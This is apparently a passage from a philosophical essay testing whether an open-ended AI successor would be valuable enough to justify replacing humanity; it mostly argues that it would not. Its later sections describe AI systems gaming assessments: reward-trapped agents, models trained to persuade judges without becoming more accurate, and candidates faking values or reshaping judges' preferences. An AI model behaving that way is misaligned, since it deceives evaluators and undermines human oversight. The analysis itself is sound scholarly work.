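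Changing the loss doesn't help much. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* explains that a predictor with finite total error soon decides almost as well as someone who knows the true process.

If the process involves chance, the observer learns the odds instead, and Hutter gives a similar bound for any process with computable odds. But even after learning that a coin is fair, the observer can't predict the tosses, and its error on the running tally grows the further ahead it looks. The ideal observer therefore finds the coin-tossing machine open-ended but not the theorem-prover, which is close to the opposite of what anyone wants. Subtracting the unavoidable error due to chance would exclude the coin, but then this observer would find almost nothing open-ended.

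Hughes and colleagues suggest that Solomonoff's predictor might make their definition less subjective. They write that if "reasonable" observers are those whose predictions eventually approximate it, such observers would eventually agree on which systems are open-ended. That may be true, but those observers would agree that no deterministic program stays open-ended for long enough to matter. Zhu and Van Roy avoid choosing an observer, but a theorem-prover gets no credit under their measure for a similar reason. An ideal reasoner already knows whatever follows from the axioms.

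Nobody can build Solomonoff's observer. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), a program can produce better and better estimates of $M$, but nobody can know how close they are. For any predictor that a real machine can run, someone can also write a deterministic program that runs the predictor and always prints whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability, so the predictor's guess is wrong at every step.

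Open-endedness therefore depends partly on the observer's limits. This needn't make it worthless, because everyone who judges a successor will have limits. López-Díaz and colleagues call biological evolution "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales, because the space of possible organisms is so large that we can expect novelty to continue. An assessor could make a similar claim about a successor if she specified the observer's memory, time and computing power. A more powerful observer might later reverse the verdict even though the successor hadn't changed.

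### Panels and chains of observers

Hughes and colleagues say that groups such as companies and governments can also be observers. If a panel votes, the result depends on the voting rule and on who the members are. With a panel of the mouse, the student and the alien, the aircraft designer fails under majority rule, but it passes if a second student replaces the mouse. Requiring unanimity would let one unsuitable member veto any system. If one vote were enough, the coin-tossing machine would pass whenever any member cared about its tally.

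A panel does better if its members pool what they know. Hughes and colleagues say that human technology is open-ended to human observers because we can compress knowledge into a form that our collective memory can hold. Nobody understands every part of an airliner, but the companies that build it do between them. Such a panel could follow a successor for longer than any one member could, though it would still fall behind eventually. Its members could also correct one another's forgetfulness and odd tastes.

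A chain of observers might avoid this limit, because no observer would have to judge an AI far more capable than itself. People would judge an AI slightly more capable than themselves. If it passed, it would judge a slightly more capable one, and so on. Similarly, a school pupil can follow her teacher, the teacher can follow a university lecturer, and the lecturer can follow a research mathematician.

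But the pupil still can't follow the mathematician. The chain shows that each system is open-ended for the one before it, and people at the start have to trust the later judgments. If each judge has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that every judge is right is 60% after ten links and 8% after fifty. Each judge must also care about the same things as the one before. People can check this at the first link, but small changes at later links could add up to a loss function that nobody at the start would have chosen. Fixing the loss function permanently would prevent this drift, but it would also exclude any kind of value that people hadn't thought of at the start.

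Each step must also be small enough for the previous judge to learn. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that open-ended intelligence requires a successor to introduce distinctions that its predecessor can't derive. The chain can still hold in that case, since a pupil who could never have invented calculus can still learn it. But some advances, possibly the most important ones, may be too large for the previous judge to learn, and the chain would break there.

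### Observers who approve

Philosophers have also used imaginary observers to explain what it means for something to be right or good. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that a moral statement is about how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-ethical fact. He is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal person.

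No aircraft or theorem would surprise someone who knows every fact. His loss would always be zero, so nothing could be novel or learnable to him. Yet he could still approve of one successor and disapprove of another. He might well prefer the happy society that no longer invents anything to the unconscious theorem-prover, although the society's old songs would not surprise even an ordinary listener.

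Firth's observer is defined by its attitudes, whereas the formal observer is defined by its predictions. A nurse and a torturer may predict a patient's pain equally well, and the formal definition would treat them as identical observers if they had the same loss function. The word "interest" hides this difference. Firth's observer is disinterested because he has no personal stake in the outcome, but he isn't indifferent to it. A formal observer can be interested in a system, meaning that it learns from it, without caring what happens to anyone in it.

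*Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) discusses theories that tie value to what people would value in suitable conditions. Lewis holds that values are the things we would be inclined to value under ideal conditions, which he takes to be the fullest possible acquaintance with the thing in imagination. He took valuing something to mean wanting to desire it, so a smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes desires them but doesn't value them.

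Lewis also asked who "we" are, which is the same problem as choosing an observer. He held that someone who calls a thing a value claims that everyone is disposed to value it or, if that is false, that a smaller group is, perhaps in the end only the speaker. If "we" are people living now, a successor's new goals count as values only if we would value them after coming to know them fully in imagination. If "we" include the successor, its own dispositions help determine whether its goals count as values.

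Lewis's test could also fail for a successor far beyond us, because people may be unable to imagine the life of a very different mind. But it can still work in some cases where a test based on prediction fails. A father may be unable to predict anything about the music his daughter writes, even after years of listening, and still be glad that she loves writing it. He only needs to know that she loves it, which he can see in her face but might not be able to find out about a machine.

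## From interesting to valuable

People often find the things they love fascinating, so it is easy to treat interest as a sign of value. No advocate of succession appears to have argued step by step that an open-ended successor would be valuable because it is interesting. Anyone who did would need five claims, each meant to follow from the one before:

1. The successor is open-ended for some observer.
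2. It is interesting to that observer.
3. It is good for that observer.
4. It is impartially good, meaning good whoever is judging.
5. It is good enough to justify replacing humanity.

A measure of open-endedness can support only the claim that the successor is open-ended. Concluding that the successor would be valuable requires further premises about minds, well-being and ethics.

### Being interested and finding something interesting

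Hughes and colleagues let the observer's loss represent what interests her, but a system that is open-ended for her may not be interesting to her. The philosopher Lorraine Besser's *The Interesting and the Pleasant* (2023) distinguishes being *interested in* something, an attitude a person often has before she starts, from finding it *interesting*, a quality of her experience. Someone can be interested in reading Kant and then find that reading him isn't interesting. Similarly, an observer who fixes her loss in advance has recorded what she is interested in, but she may still feel no curiosity when she watches the system.

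Besser describes an interesting experience as a state of cognitive arousal that depends heavily on what the person brings to it. She imagines two readers of a biography of the novelist Jack Kerouac. Ingrid can't put it down and plans to read all ten current biographies. Anna learns that Kerouac left his daughter behind, has to force herself to finish, and never chooses to think about him again. Ingrid and Anna might predict equally well, in which case they would count as the same observer under the formal definition, like the nurse and the torturer. Besser thinks nobody can state in general which combinations of person and activity produce interest. Expectations, values and personality can all matter, and sometimes an author's style "clicks". If she is right, no formula built from prediction errors will capture what makes an experience interesting.

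An advocate could make the weaker claim that open-ended systems tend to interest people, even if some remain indifferent. Besser notes that when people call a book interesting, they mean that readers tend to find it so. Psychologists could test the claim about open-ended systems, but the nearest existing evidence isn't encouraging, since novelty did little better than chance at picking out the theorems that mathematicians select. The claim also requires an observer who has experiences. The image model in ASAL can score a simulation as highly novel, but there is no good reason to think that it finds anything absorbing.

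### Is interesting experience good for the person who has it?

In *The psychologically rich life* (2020), Besser and the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi describe a life full of varied, interesting experiences and deep emotions, some of them vicarious. They contrast it with a monotonous life of routines. Besser later argued that the interesting is good in itself for whoever experiences it, as pleasure is. People who have had an absorbing conversation know from the experience itself that it was worth having. They want more, and they treat the fact that something is interesting as a reason to do it. None of this depends on success, skill or the worth of the thing that absorbs them. Besser doesn't claim that the interesting outweighs other goods.

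One objection is that being attracted to something doesn't show that it is valuable. Besser dislikes seafood combined with cheese, for example, but her dislike implies nothing about the combination's value. She replies by adapting the philosopher Ben Bramble's view that nothing further explains why a pleasant feeling makes an experience good, and that no further explanation is needed. She says the same about interest. But this reply will convince only people who can set aside the pleasure that usually comes with an interesting experience and still think that something good is left.

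The psychologist Todd Kashdan, in *Psychological Richness*, reports another objection, from a draft paper that hasn't yet been peer reviewed. The critics say that supporters wrongly infer that everyone would benefit from psychological richness because some people value it. Kashdan compares an adventurer with a monk who has spent decades in a stone room, mostly feeling content. The adventurer's love of intense experiences shows what is good for her, but not what is good for him. Most people's ideals seem closer to the monk's contentment. *An Infectious Silver Lining* reports a survey of almost 4,000 people in nine countries, in which between 50% and 70% described their ideal life as happy and between 25% and 38% as meaningful. Kashdan writes that a psychologically rich life comes a distant third when people have to choose.

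Besser can answer that people respond to the same good to different degrees, as they do to pleasure, and that the monk may find meditation absorbing. This answer is compatible with the claim that interest adds something to a life. But a successor chosen for its endless novelty would specialize in a good that most people rank below happiness and meaning.

New and interesting experiences can also be terrible. The critics point out that starvation or a war zone would count toward a rich life if it changed someone's perspective, and *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life* (Oishi and Cha, 2026) found that grief was one of the emotions that best characterized a rich life. An assessor who counted new kinds of experience, whether good or bad, would give a successor credit for creating new kinds of agony.

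### Hume, Moore and the fascinating disaster

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what *is* to claims about what *ought* to be without explaining how. The same problem arises if we infer that a successor is good from the fact that it keeps surprising an observer. However many surprises we record, the inference needs a further premise, such as that whatever interests someone is, to that extent, good for her. That premise would complete the inference, but it is an ethical claim, and no measurement of the successor can support it.

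G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that no such premise can be true by definition. Anyone who asks whether a bachelor is unmarried hasn't understood the word, but someone can understand every word in "This interests her, but is it good?" and still ask it. Moore thought this kind of question stays open for every natural property that philosophers might identify with goodness.

Naturalists, who think that goodness is a natural property, reply that in 1700 a competent speaker could have wondered whether water was H₂O, although it was. Two words can differ in meaning and still name the same thing, so an open question doesn't prove that there are two things. This is a good reply to Moore, but it doesn't show that goodness is interest. Chemists accepted that water is H₂O because it explained a great deal, such as why an electric current splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. The theory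 that goodness is interest explains much less. It can't explain why relief from a toothache is good, or why it is good for a baby to hear the same lullaby every night.

A volcanologist may find an eruption above her own town the most interesting thing she has ever seen and still have no reason to want it. Philosophers discuss similar cases as the problem of *the wrong kind of reason*. Their stock example is a demon who threatens to torture you unless you admire him. The threat gives you a reason to admire him but doesn't make him admirable. Similarly, fascination is a reason to pay attention to something, but the wrong kind of reason to approve of it.

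Besser accepts that a reader who finds Charles Manson's crimes interesting gets something of value from reading about them, although moral values may outweigh it. For her, that value lies in the reader's experience and doesn't make the crimes any better. If a successor's work is good because it absorbs the people who watch it, replacing those people removes the good. An advocate of succession therefore has to find the value in the lives of the successor's own members.

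### Valuable to whom?

Sigal Samuel claims in her Vox article on successionists that value is always value to someone. This claim has a mild reading and a strong one. On the mild reading, nothing is good unless it is good *for* some being. A successor whose members enjoyed their lives would easily meet this condition, and only a successor with no one in it would fail.

On the strong reading, things have value only from somebody's standpoint, so there is no neutral ranking of humans and machines. The inference from interesting to valuable then shows only that something is good for a particular observer, and humans are entitled to favor humans. But the successors are equally entitled to favor themselves, and the strong reading doesn't settle whose preference should win. Many people also won't accept its implication that someone who doesn't mind a stranger's pain is making no mistake, because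 the pain is bad only from the standpoint of those who mind it.

*Nonhuman Value*, a survey by Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), shows another weakness in relying on standpoints. It divides moral theories into subject-based ones, which start from what a chosen group of beings value, and object-based ones, which hold that some things have value whatever anyone thinks. A subject-based theory must specify whose views count. Owe and colleagues point out that manufacturers could mass-produce machines with moral views, which could then outvote humans. The fact that humans are valuable to humans would protect them only if the rules excluded the machines or limited their votes.

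Someone who rejects the strong reading can still reach impartial value by adding up what is good for each being. If interesting experience is good for whoever has it, and everyone's good counts equally, then a world with more of it is better, other things being equal. This follows the total view in population ethics, which *Population Ethics* summarizes as ranking populations by the total amount of well-being they contain. A conscious successor whose members found their world endlessly interesting would then be impartially good. But its value would come from its members' well-being, of which interest is only a part, so a happy successor that outside observers found boring could be just as good.

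### Does a good have to be new?

On the total view, a second happy life counts as much as the first, even if the two are identical. The happy society that no longer invents anything therefore does very well, and novelty matters only if it makes lives better. An advocate who wants novelty to count for more needs a theory that values variety for its own sake.

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill drafts such a theory, which he is developing with Christian Tarsney. He judges a world of very different excellent lives to be better than a world of the same size that contains only copies of the best of those lives, and shows that almost every standard theory implies the opposite. Suppose three different lives have well-being of 10, 9 and 8. Raising all three to 10 is an improvement, since two people gain and nobody loses. A theory that looks only at levels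 of well-being ranks three copies of the best life equal to these improved lives, since the copies also have well-being of 10. The copies are therefore better than the original three lives. Anyone who prefers the varied world has to reject one of these steps. MacAskill accepts the principles behind them only for comparisons that hold variety fixed.

MacAskill gives four arguments for valuing variety. First, it seems a loss if a future repeats a single perfect moment almost endlessly and omits another that is very nearly as wonderful. Second, given an extremely long life, most people would choose many kinds of joy over one repeated joy, even if the repetition never bored them, and he thinks that what holds within a life should carry some weight across lives. Third, he argues that the first creation of Michelangelo's *David* was worth more than any replica. Fourth, giving weight to variety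 helps with other problems in population ethics.

A reader of *Population ethics and the value of variety* observes that people want sameness as well as variety within their lives, for example by keeping one religion from childhood to death. If wanting variety within a life is a reason for variety between people, then by the same reasoning it would be better if everyone shared a religion. The argument from a single life therefore supports variety between people only in matters where people want variety for themselves.

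The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that making a world of copies more varied makes someone worse off and benefits nobody. In a post answering comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill accepts that the claim that variety makes a world better is about the pattern of value in the world as a whole. He replies that forbidding such claims would also rule out valuing nature or art apart from anyone's welfare. His position is consistent, but it means accepting that variety needn't be good for anyone. People who agree with Samuel will see that as a reason to reject the theory.

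Even on MacAskill's theory, a second identical life adds almost as much value as the first, and the discount for repetition matters only when there are very many near-duplicates. One reader of Forethought's newsletter thinks this discount goes too far, because a new happy person is a delight however many similar minds exist.

In *Valuing Diversity* (2024), the legal scholar Michael Livermore describes a thought experiment that helps separate valuing variety in itself from valuing it as a means. A society sends ships, each carrying embryos for a million people, to settle around distant stars. It can launch many ships with genetically identical populations or fewer ships with unique ones. Unique populations offer insurance against unforeseen dangers, and colonists who know that others are living nearly the same lives might care less about their own projects. Livermore then removes both reasons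 by stipulating that the identical colonies produce more total well-being even after allowing for the risks, and that the colonists don't care that they have copies. He still sees a reason to prefer the unique colonies. A reader who no longer sees any reason to prefer them valued variety only for its effects.

Novelty is certainly valuable as a means. It brings new medicines, better crops and solutions to unforeseen problems. But it also brings new weapons, and this argument gives no reason to value a successor whose inventions are useful to nobody.

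The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats novelty as one value among many. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, he imagines a mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition. It spends the rest of time replaying "a single highly optimized experience". The passage supports the view that a future without novelty would lose something enormous, but not the view that a future with novelty would be good. Yudkowsky's larger point is that value is fragile, so leaving out one ingredient can ruin the result. A successor that had novelty but lacked kindness would also be missing an ingredient. Katja Grace, another AI researcher, has replied that it doesn't seem hard to specify something much better than the endless replay. If she is right, values are more robust than Yudkowsky fears, but novelty is still only one of them.

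Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) supports growth differently. It holds that a good human life develops human nature to a high degree, including the body and the capacities to understand the world and carry out plans. The theory is based on human nature, so it doesn't obviously apply to machines. An advocate could extend it to any rational being, and a successor that kept increasing its understanding would then do well even if no one found it interesting. But a child who learns to read develops a capacity that billions of people already have. A society that taught its children all its old songs and crafts could therefore do well by this theory without inventing anything.

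None of these theories makes endless novelty good in itself. MacAskill and Livermore value a wide range of good experiences, and a world of a million very different happy societies could provide that range even if none of them ever changed. On MacAskill's theory, each region of possible experience can add only a limited amount of value, so the value of a successor that expanded forever would approach a maximum. The criterion rewards expansion that continues without limit, but on his theory the later stages of that expansion would add almost nothing.

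### A world with nobody in it

The theorem-prover that feels nothing is the hardest case for the inference from open-endedness to value, because it could pass a test of open-endedness with nobody to benefit. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* contains a version of this objection on a larger scale. It is a reply to Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who suggested preparing AI successors as insurance against human extinction. It describes a world of unconscious systems like AlphaZero, with equivalents in science, morality and culture, that keep advancing their fields without any conscious being noticing. The commentary expresses doubt that such a world would have much value.

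The commentary supports this doubt with a thought experiment. Suppose you could live many extra years in a state like sleepwalking, unaware of everything you did. You might acquire encyclopedic knowledge, play the piano superbly and finish your novel, but no conscious being would ever read it. The commentary predicts that few people would want those years. This is a strong appeal to intuition, but it concerns what people want for themselves. Somebody could decline the extra years and still think the finished novel was worth having in the world.

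An unconscious successor's work produces no interesting experiences if no conscious being sees it, even if, as the successor's defenders might reply, the work is interesting because it would absorb anyone who saw it. The books in a forgotten library are interesting in Besser's sense, that people tend to find them interesting, but they add no interesting experience to the world while nobody reads them.

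A bolder reply is that some things are good even if nobody ever experiences them. Moore imagined a beautiful world and a hideous one, both forever without inhabitants, and thought there was reason to prefer the beautiful one. Livermore sees no moral difference between the two. *The reified referent* proposes testing any claim about value by restating it in terms of what some being feels or will feel. If that is impossible, the claim treats an abstraction as though it had feelings. By this test, even truth is good only as a means. But the test assumes that only feelings matter, which Moore denied, so it can't settle the dispute.

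The object-based reply works better for some objects than for others. Many people find it plausible that a deep proof or a beautiful landscape has some value of its own, but it is much less plausible that anything with a high score on a formula does. One reader of *Alignment and succession* says that if your math makes a uniform gas cloud the most valuable thing there is, "you should be extremely skeptical". An advocate would have to name the valuable kind of object and then show that the successor makes it, and the measures could not help with either task.

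The last option is to widen the class of beings for whom things can be good. In *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, Pumo proposes that what is good for any agent, conscious or not, is more choice. Pumo measures an agent's good by its options and ignores its internal rewards. This avoids the implication that repeatedly beating a chess program might be torture because the program assigns low scores to losing positions. Connected agents also count for much more than isolated ones, just as a human being can do things that the same number of separate cells could not. On this theory, a theorem-prover would have some value if its results opened up possibilities for others. Pumo calls the proposal "extremely speculative", and accepting it would also mean giving up the widespread belief that a being has to feel something before anything can matter to it.

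### Which theories let the argument through

The table shows what each theory would have to add for an open-ended successor to count as impartially good, along with the verdict on two of the test cases.

| Theory | Added premise | Unconscious theorem-prover | Happy society that invents nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | The members are conscious, and novelty improves their lives | No value | Full value |
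| Variety of experience (MacAskill, Livermore) | New products bring new kinds of good experience | No value | Valuable, though many near-copies may count for less |
| Perfectionism for all rational beings | New products come from growing abilities | Depends on whether it can know or understand anything | Valuable if members develop their abilities |
| Choice for all agents (Pumo) | New products widen what agents can do | Some value if others can use its results | Valuable, though its options have stopped growing |
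| Value in objects | The products belong to a valuable kind, such as knowledge or beauty | Valuable | Valuable partly for its songs |
| Value only from a standpoint (strong reading of Samuel) | None is enough | Depends on who is judging | Depends on who is judging |

On most of these theories, a measure of novelty would add little if an assessor could already establish that a successor's members were conscious and that their lives were getting better, and it wouldn't help if she couldn't. Variety of experience is a partial exception, because a measure could apply directly to the experiences if she had some way to observe them.

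The inference probably seems persuasive because several of the added premises have usually been true together when the makers of new things were people.

### Why "valuable" doesn't reach "should replace us"

If one of these theories is right and a successor would be impartially good, that is a reason to create it. Replacing humanity would need a further justification, because the successor might exist alongside humans.

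MacAskill's theory shows how much the difference can matter. In a simplified version, each cell in a three-by-three grid represents a kind of experience. Well-being of one kind spreads equally over its own cell and the neighboring cells, including diagonal ones, and a cell that receives $x$ units adds $x/(x+1)$ to the value of the world. If humans are at the middle of the top edge and a uniform machine successor is at the middle of the bottom edge, the well-being of each spreads over six cells, and both reach the middle row.

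| World | Units of well-being | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 6 | 3 |
| Machines only | 6 | 3 |
| Machines only | 12 | 4 |
| Machines only | 30 | 5 |
| Humans and machines | 6 each | 5 |

The machines alone would need 30 units of well-being to match what the two groups achieve together with 12. On the same theory, a future without any machine or alien forms of life would also miss most of what is possible, so MacAskill's view supports adding new kinds of mind to the ones that exist. But it doesn't protect humans absolutely. Machines with more than 30 units would score higher than the mixed world in the table, and little would be lost by leaving humans out if a successor were varied enough to fill the whole grid, including the human part.

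Coexistence might require little sacrifice, given the size of the universe. In a comment on *Why I am not a successionist*, one reader suggests that people with ordinary values keep everything within a billion light years and transhumanists take the rest. Another replies that present-day people don't want to risk everything they care about for someone else's small chance of a utopia. The division would indeed have to last a very long time between unequal parties. But anyone arguing for replacement still has to explain why sharing is impossible, and the definition of open-endedness has no bearing on that.

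If sharing were impossible, the claims of the people replaced would still count. A surgeon who killed a healthy patient and used his organs to save five others would produce more well-being but would still wrong the patient he killed. Most people conclude that a better outcome doesn't always justify the act that produces it. Utilitarians often answer that killing patients would be a bad policy because everyone would become afraid of hospitals. That answer is weaker here, because after a complete replacement nobody would be left to be afraid. A strict utilitarian could therefore accept replacement if she were confident that the successors' lives would be much better and that the two groups couldn't share the future.

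In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery says she wouldn't kill or sterilize her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She bases this on a preference for her own kind, which she says biology has hardwired into her. One commenter objects that he also has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to resist it. His objection shows that a hardwired preference isn't necessarily right, but not that hers is wrong. Her case also doesn't need biology, since a friend of the family could oppose the replacement just as firmly on the grounds that the people who would die have lives of their own.

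Some successionists hope that something of us would survive. At the symposium Samuel attended, a researcher from a major AI company told her that human extinction would be acceptable because AI has learned from human text, so the human spirit would live on. A great deal of culture might survive, but we would still be dead, and its survival wouldn't compensate us, just as the letters a widow keeps don't bring back her husband or compensate him for his death.

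The argument also requires every step to be sound. An assessor who was certain that a successor was open-ended, and gave each of the four remaining steps an 80% chance of being sound given the ones before it, should give the conclusion a probability of about 41%. Even 80% per step is generous, and few people would hand the planet to a successor with a 41% chance of being right.

A successor's value could settle the matter in two situations that don't require replacing anyone. In the first, which Lavazza and Vilaça have in mind, humanity is dying out from a cause other than the successor. The successor then only needs to be better than nothing, and even Panickssery makes an exception for this case.

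The second is slow change that each generation endorses. Panickssery accepts this if every generation descends from the one before and nobody replaces anybody at any particular moment. She contrasts it with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas might make a better world than the chimpanzees would have, but she cares about every generation along the way, and values her children "independently from their capacity to produce grandchildren". Under the successor criterion, a generation that expands nothing matters only for what it might lead to.

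## What a usable test could contain

Open-endedness alone doesn't show that a successor would be valuable, but an assessor could still use a measure of it in several ways. She could accept any successor that scores well, reject any that scores badly, treat a falling score as a warning, or use the score as one of several criteria. The table shows how the three test cases fare. Its last row is a guess at what most people would say.

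| | Factory that copies one device | Unconscious theorem-prover | Happy society that invents nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and learnability | Fails | Passes while the observer can keep up | Fails |
| Bit-equivalent | Fails | Fails, unless unproved statements count as random and the results combine | Fails |
| Evolutionary activity | Fails | Fails, unless its stock of useful lemmas grows by a steady percentage | Fails, with some credit for keeping its songs |
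| Assembly index and copy number | Close to the maximum | Zero with one copy of each theorem, high with two | High |
| Successor criterion | No value | No value on Faggella's view, perhaps some on Weinbaum's | Low |
| Common judgment | Worthless | Doubtful | Good |

The scores differ from common judgment mainly in the last column. Every measure that rewards novelty gives both the society and the factory failing scores. Assembly theory scores the society high but gives the factory nearly full marks too. Only the activity statistics score the society above the factory, and no score depends on whether the society's members are happy. The measures do better in the first column, where three of the four give mere repetition a low score, at least if the factory doesn't game them.

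### Accepting, rejecting and warning

A high score isn't enough to show that a successor would be valuable, though relying on it alone would spare the assessor from deciding whether a machine can feel. Hughes and colleagues don't treat a high score on their own definition as sufficient. They write that a powerful open-ended system with unsolved safety problems "is not a beneficial open-ended system", and that people shouldn't be trying to build one. Sheth and colleagues imagine a system that makes one scientific discovery after another, some of which make dangerous biological agents possible. If a laboratory designed deadlier germs every year, each building on the last, its designs could be as novel and learnable as a vaccine laboratory's.

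There is a better case for rejecting any successor that scores badly. Hughes and colleagues argue that people will need open-ended discovery to manage the risks of superhuman intelligence, much as societies have developed new norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable people. A successor will face new risks too. The happy society, for example, might not survive an unfamiliar plague.

However, this is a reason to want a successor that *can* invent, and the measures record only what it has invented. Borg and colleagues think the abilities behind human culture probably existed well before circumstances allowed our ancestors to use them. An assessor who had scored those ancestors on their output would have rejected them. A society that has stopped inventing because it is content would also get the same score as one that has forgotten how. An assessor could tell the two apart by giving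 each an unfamiliar problem to solve, but that would be a different test from measuring their output.

A falling score is more useful as a warning. POET trains simulated agents on terrains that change along with them. Hughes and colleagues also count it as open-ended, but they expect it to stall once the agents can cross every terrain that its settings can describe. As with DeepMind's AdA, the plateau would indicate a limit that somebody could change.

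Borg and colleagues call cultural evolution bounded when the ability to pass on, keep or modify traits is limited or missing. According to one theory, ape traditions stay simple because each ape largely reinvents a behavior for itself, so the group never gets far beyond what a single animal could discover. If the novelty of a successor's culture fell, the assessor could check whether its members had stopped learning from one another. She might instead find that they were content, in which case the warning would have done no harm.

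A steady score shouldn't reassure her, because the germ laboratory would never set off the alarm. The alarm might also come late. López-Díaz and colleagues point out that classifying a system as open-ended doesn't explain how it became so, and without an explanation it is hard to foresee when the novelty will stop.

### A longer list

A list could also include consciousness, welfare and conduct, but these are at least as hard to assess as open-endedness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

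Some doubters of AI consciousness say that a conscious system must be autopoietic, meaning that it maintains and constructs itself. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sees no reason to accept this requirement and describes an AI system that would minimally meet it. If he is right, developers could meet the requirement without making anything that feels. Formal tests of value have the same problem, because an AI successor could pass one without being valuable.

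The item on welfare has to cover whether the members' lives are *good*, since endless new kinds of agony would satisfy the items on consciousness and open-endedness. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) discusses the fear that conscious machines could cause an explosion of suffering. It also raises the problem that, if moral status rises with cognitive or emotional capacity, machines with superhuman capacities might have a legitimate claim to scarce resources, even at humanity's expense.

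The item on conduct should therefore cover how the successor treats beings that already exist. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* borrows the example of a machine that infects all of humanity with cancer to find a cure as fast as possible, and such a machine might be very inventive.

The test shouldn't add its items into a total score, because enough novelty could then make up for cruelty. A better test would require a pass on consciousness, welfare and conduct, and use the measure of open-endedness only as a warning. The happy society would then pass. An advocate of the successor criterion could fairly object that this abandons the criterion, since a successor that never expanded anything could inherit the future. But anyone who agrees with the last row of the table has already rejected the criterion.

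### Values as the artifacts

An assessor could try to close the gap between valuers and their products by treating the successor's values as the artifacts and recording every year what its members care about and how strongly. Borg and colleagues already count beliefs and norms among the traits a culture passes on, so this isn't far-fetched.

Suppose the record gives honesty a strength of 10, and every year a coin toss raises or lowers it by 1. The record is then a random walk, which is novel and learnable forever, so the successor passes the test even if it loses its values by accident. The chance that honesty falls to zero within a hundred years is about 32%, and below zero the successor would prefer lies. If it has ten such values that move independently, the chance that at least one reaches zero in that time is about 98%.

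Bedau and colleagues' statistics would do better here, because a neutral shadow shows how long a value would last by chance. But they would credit any value that spreads well. Borg and colleagues note that calling a cultural trait adaptive may mean only that it spreads well from mind to mind, and that a tradition can accumulate useless or harmful changes. For example, a rule that members must recruit others and shun anyone who leaves could outlast many kinder rules.

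Growth differs from drift in why the values change. A successor that starts to care about insects because it has learned that they feel pain has a reason, which it would lack if its values had changed at random. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) suggests that a superintelligence could reformulate its basic moral principles "when warranted by new evidence". Somebody then has to judge which changes the evidence warrants. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) sees no reason why a superintelligence should keep conventional human values, and expects it to optimize them into a new system. But optimizing values requires a standard for judging the new ones better than the old, and the paper admits there is no guarantee that a superintelligence with such a system would live in harmony with humans.

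Statistics on the record can't replace this judgment. A careful reasoner can't usually predict which way she will change her mind, because if she could foresee that next year's arguments would persuade her to care more about honesty, she would already have a reason to care more about it now. A successor moved by arguments could therefore leave a record very similar to that of one moved by coin tosses.

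Requiring members to know the reason for every value they hold would be too strict. Borg and colleagues describe food taboos in Fiji that protect pregnant women from miscarriage in ways that aren't apparent to the people who follow them. A more lenient condition is endorsement on reflection, which means that members would still accept a value if they understood how they came to hold it and what it does. The Fijian women would probably endorse the taboos, but people who joined a group for fear of being shunned might not endorse its rules.

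A test that relies on reflection also has to specify whose reflection counts. If a drug made people cruel, they might reflect on their cruelty and approve of it. Asking their earlier selves would catch this case, but it would also block real progress, since many slaveholders would have rejected the values of their great-grandchildren. The assessor has to decide whether the reflection was good and the reasons sound. Those are ethical judgments, and she would need to make them even if she could predict the successor's values perfectly.

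### Training for the test

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, in 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let a curious agent change the channel. The agent's reward was supposed to make it explore, but it collected the reward without exploring and learned to reach the goal of the maze much more slowly. Hughes and colleagues call such distractions "stochastic traps".

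Using human judges doesn't solve the problem. Sheth and colleagues cite work by Jiaxin Wen and others on language models trained to win people's approval. The training made the models better at convincing people with limited time that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. A panel judging a successor's discoveries could be persuaded in the same way, and the material would be much harder to judge.

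If the assessor treats a machine's values as the artifacts and learns them by asking, cheating becomes even easier, because the machine could claim a new value every year. She could look at how it uses its resources instead, but a machine trained on her test could learn to devote a little to each value it claims.

The candidate could also change what the judges prefer. Sheth and colleagues worry that after long exposure to a system's products, people's preferences might adapt to the system rather than the other way around. Fixing the observer's loss in advance keeps the formula the same, but a new panel of judges who grew up with the successor's music and science could still write a new formula that suits the successor better.

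Even training that appears to succeed might not produce the intended motive. Sheth and colleagues give the example of evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures who want sugar. Developers who selected machines for surprising people might likewise produce machines that want something else, which happened to surprise people during training. That other goal could be harmless or terrible, and developers couldn't tell which from the score.

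The pressure to cheat on a measure depends on what its score is used for. Developers have much less reason to cheat when only they see the score and use it as a warning to help them find faults, which is another argument for using the measures that way.

### Surprise before an irreversible handover

Before a handover, an assessor can observe only a prototype. Sheth and colleagues argue that one-time testing can't establish the safety of an open-ended system, because what she judged safe may not represent what comes later. They write $R_t(A)$ for the harm she expects from artifact $A$, given what she knows at time $t$, and call the artifact acceptable if this is at most some threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails if

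$$\exists\, t < t' < t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

In this formula, the assessor accepts one future artifact, but a later one exceeds the threshold. Both estimates use what she knows at time $t$, so she already expects the danger. It is more worrying if both estimates are acceptable at the time of the handover and she later discovers that the second was wrong.

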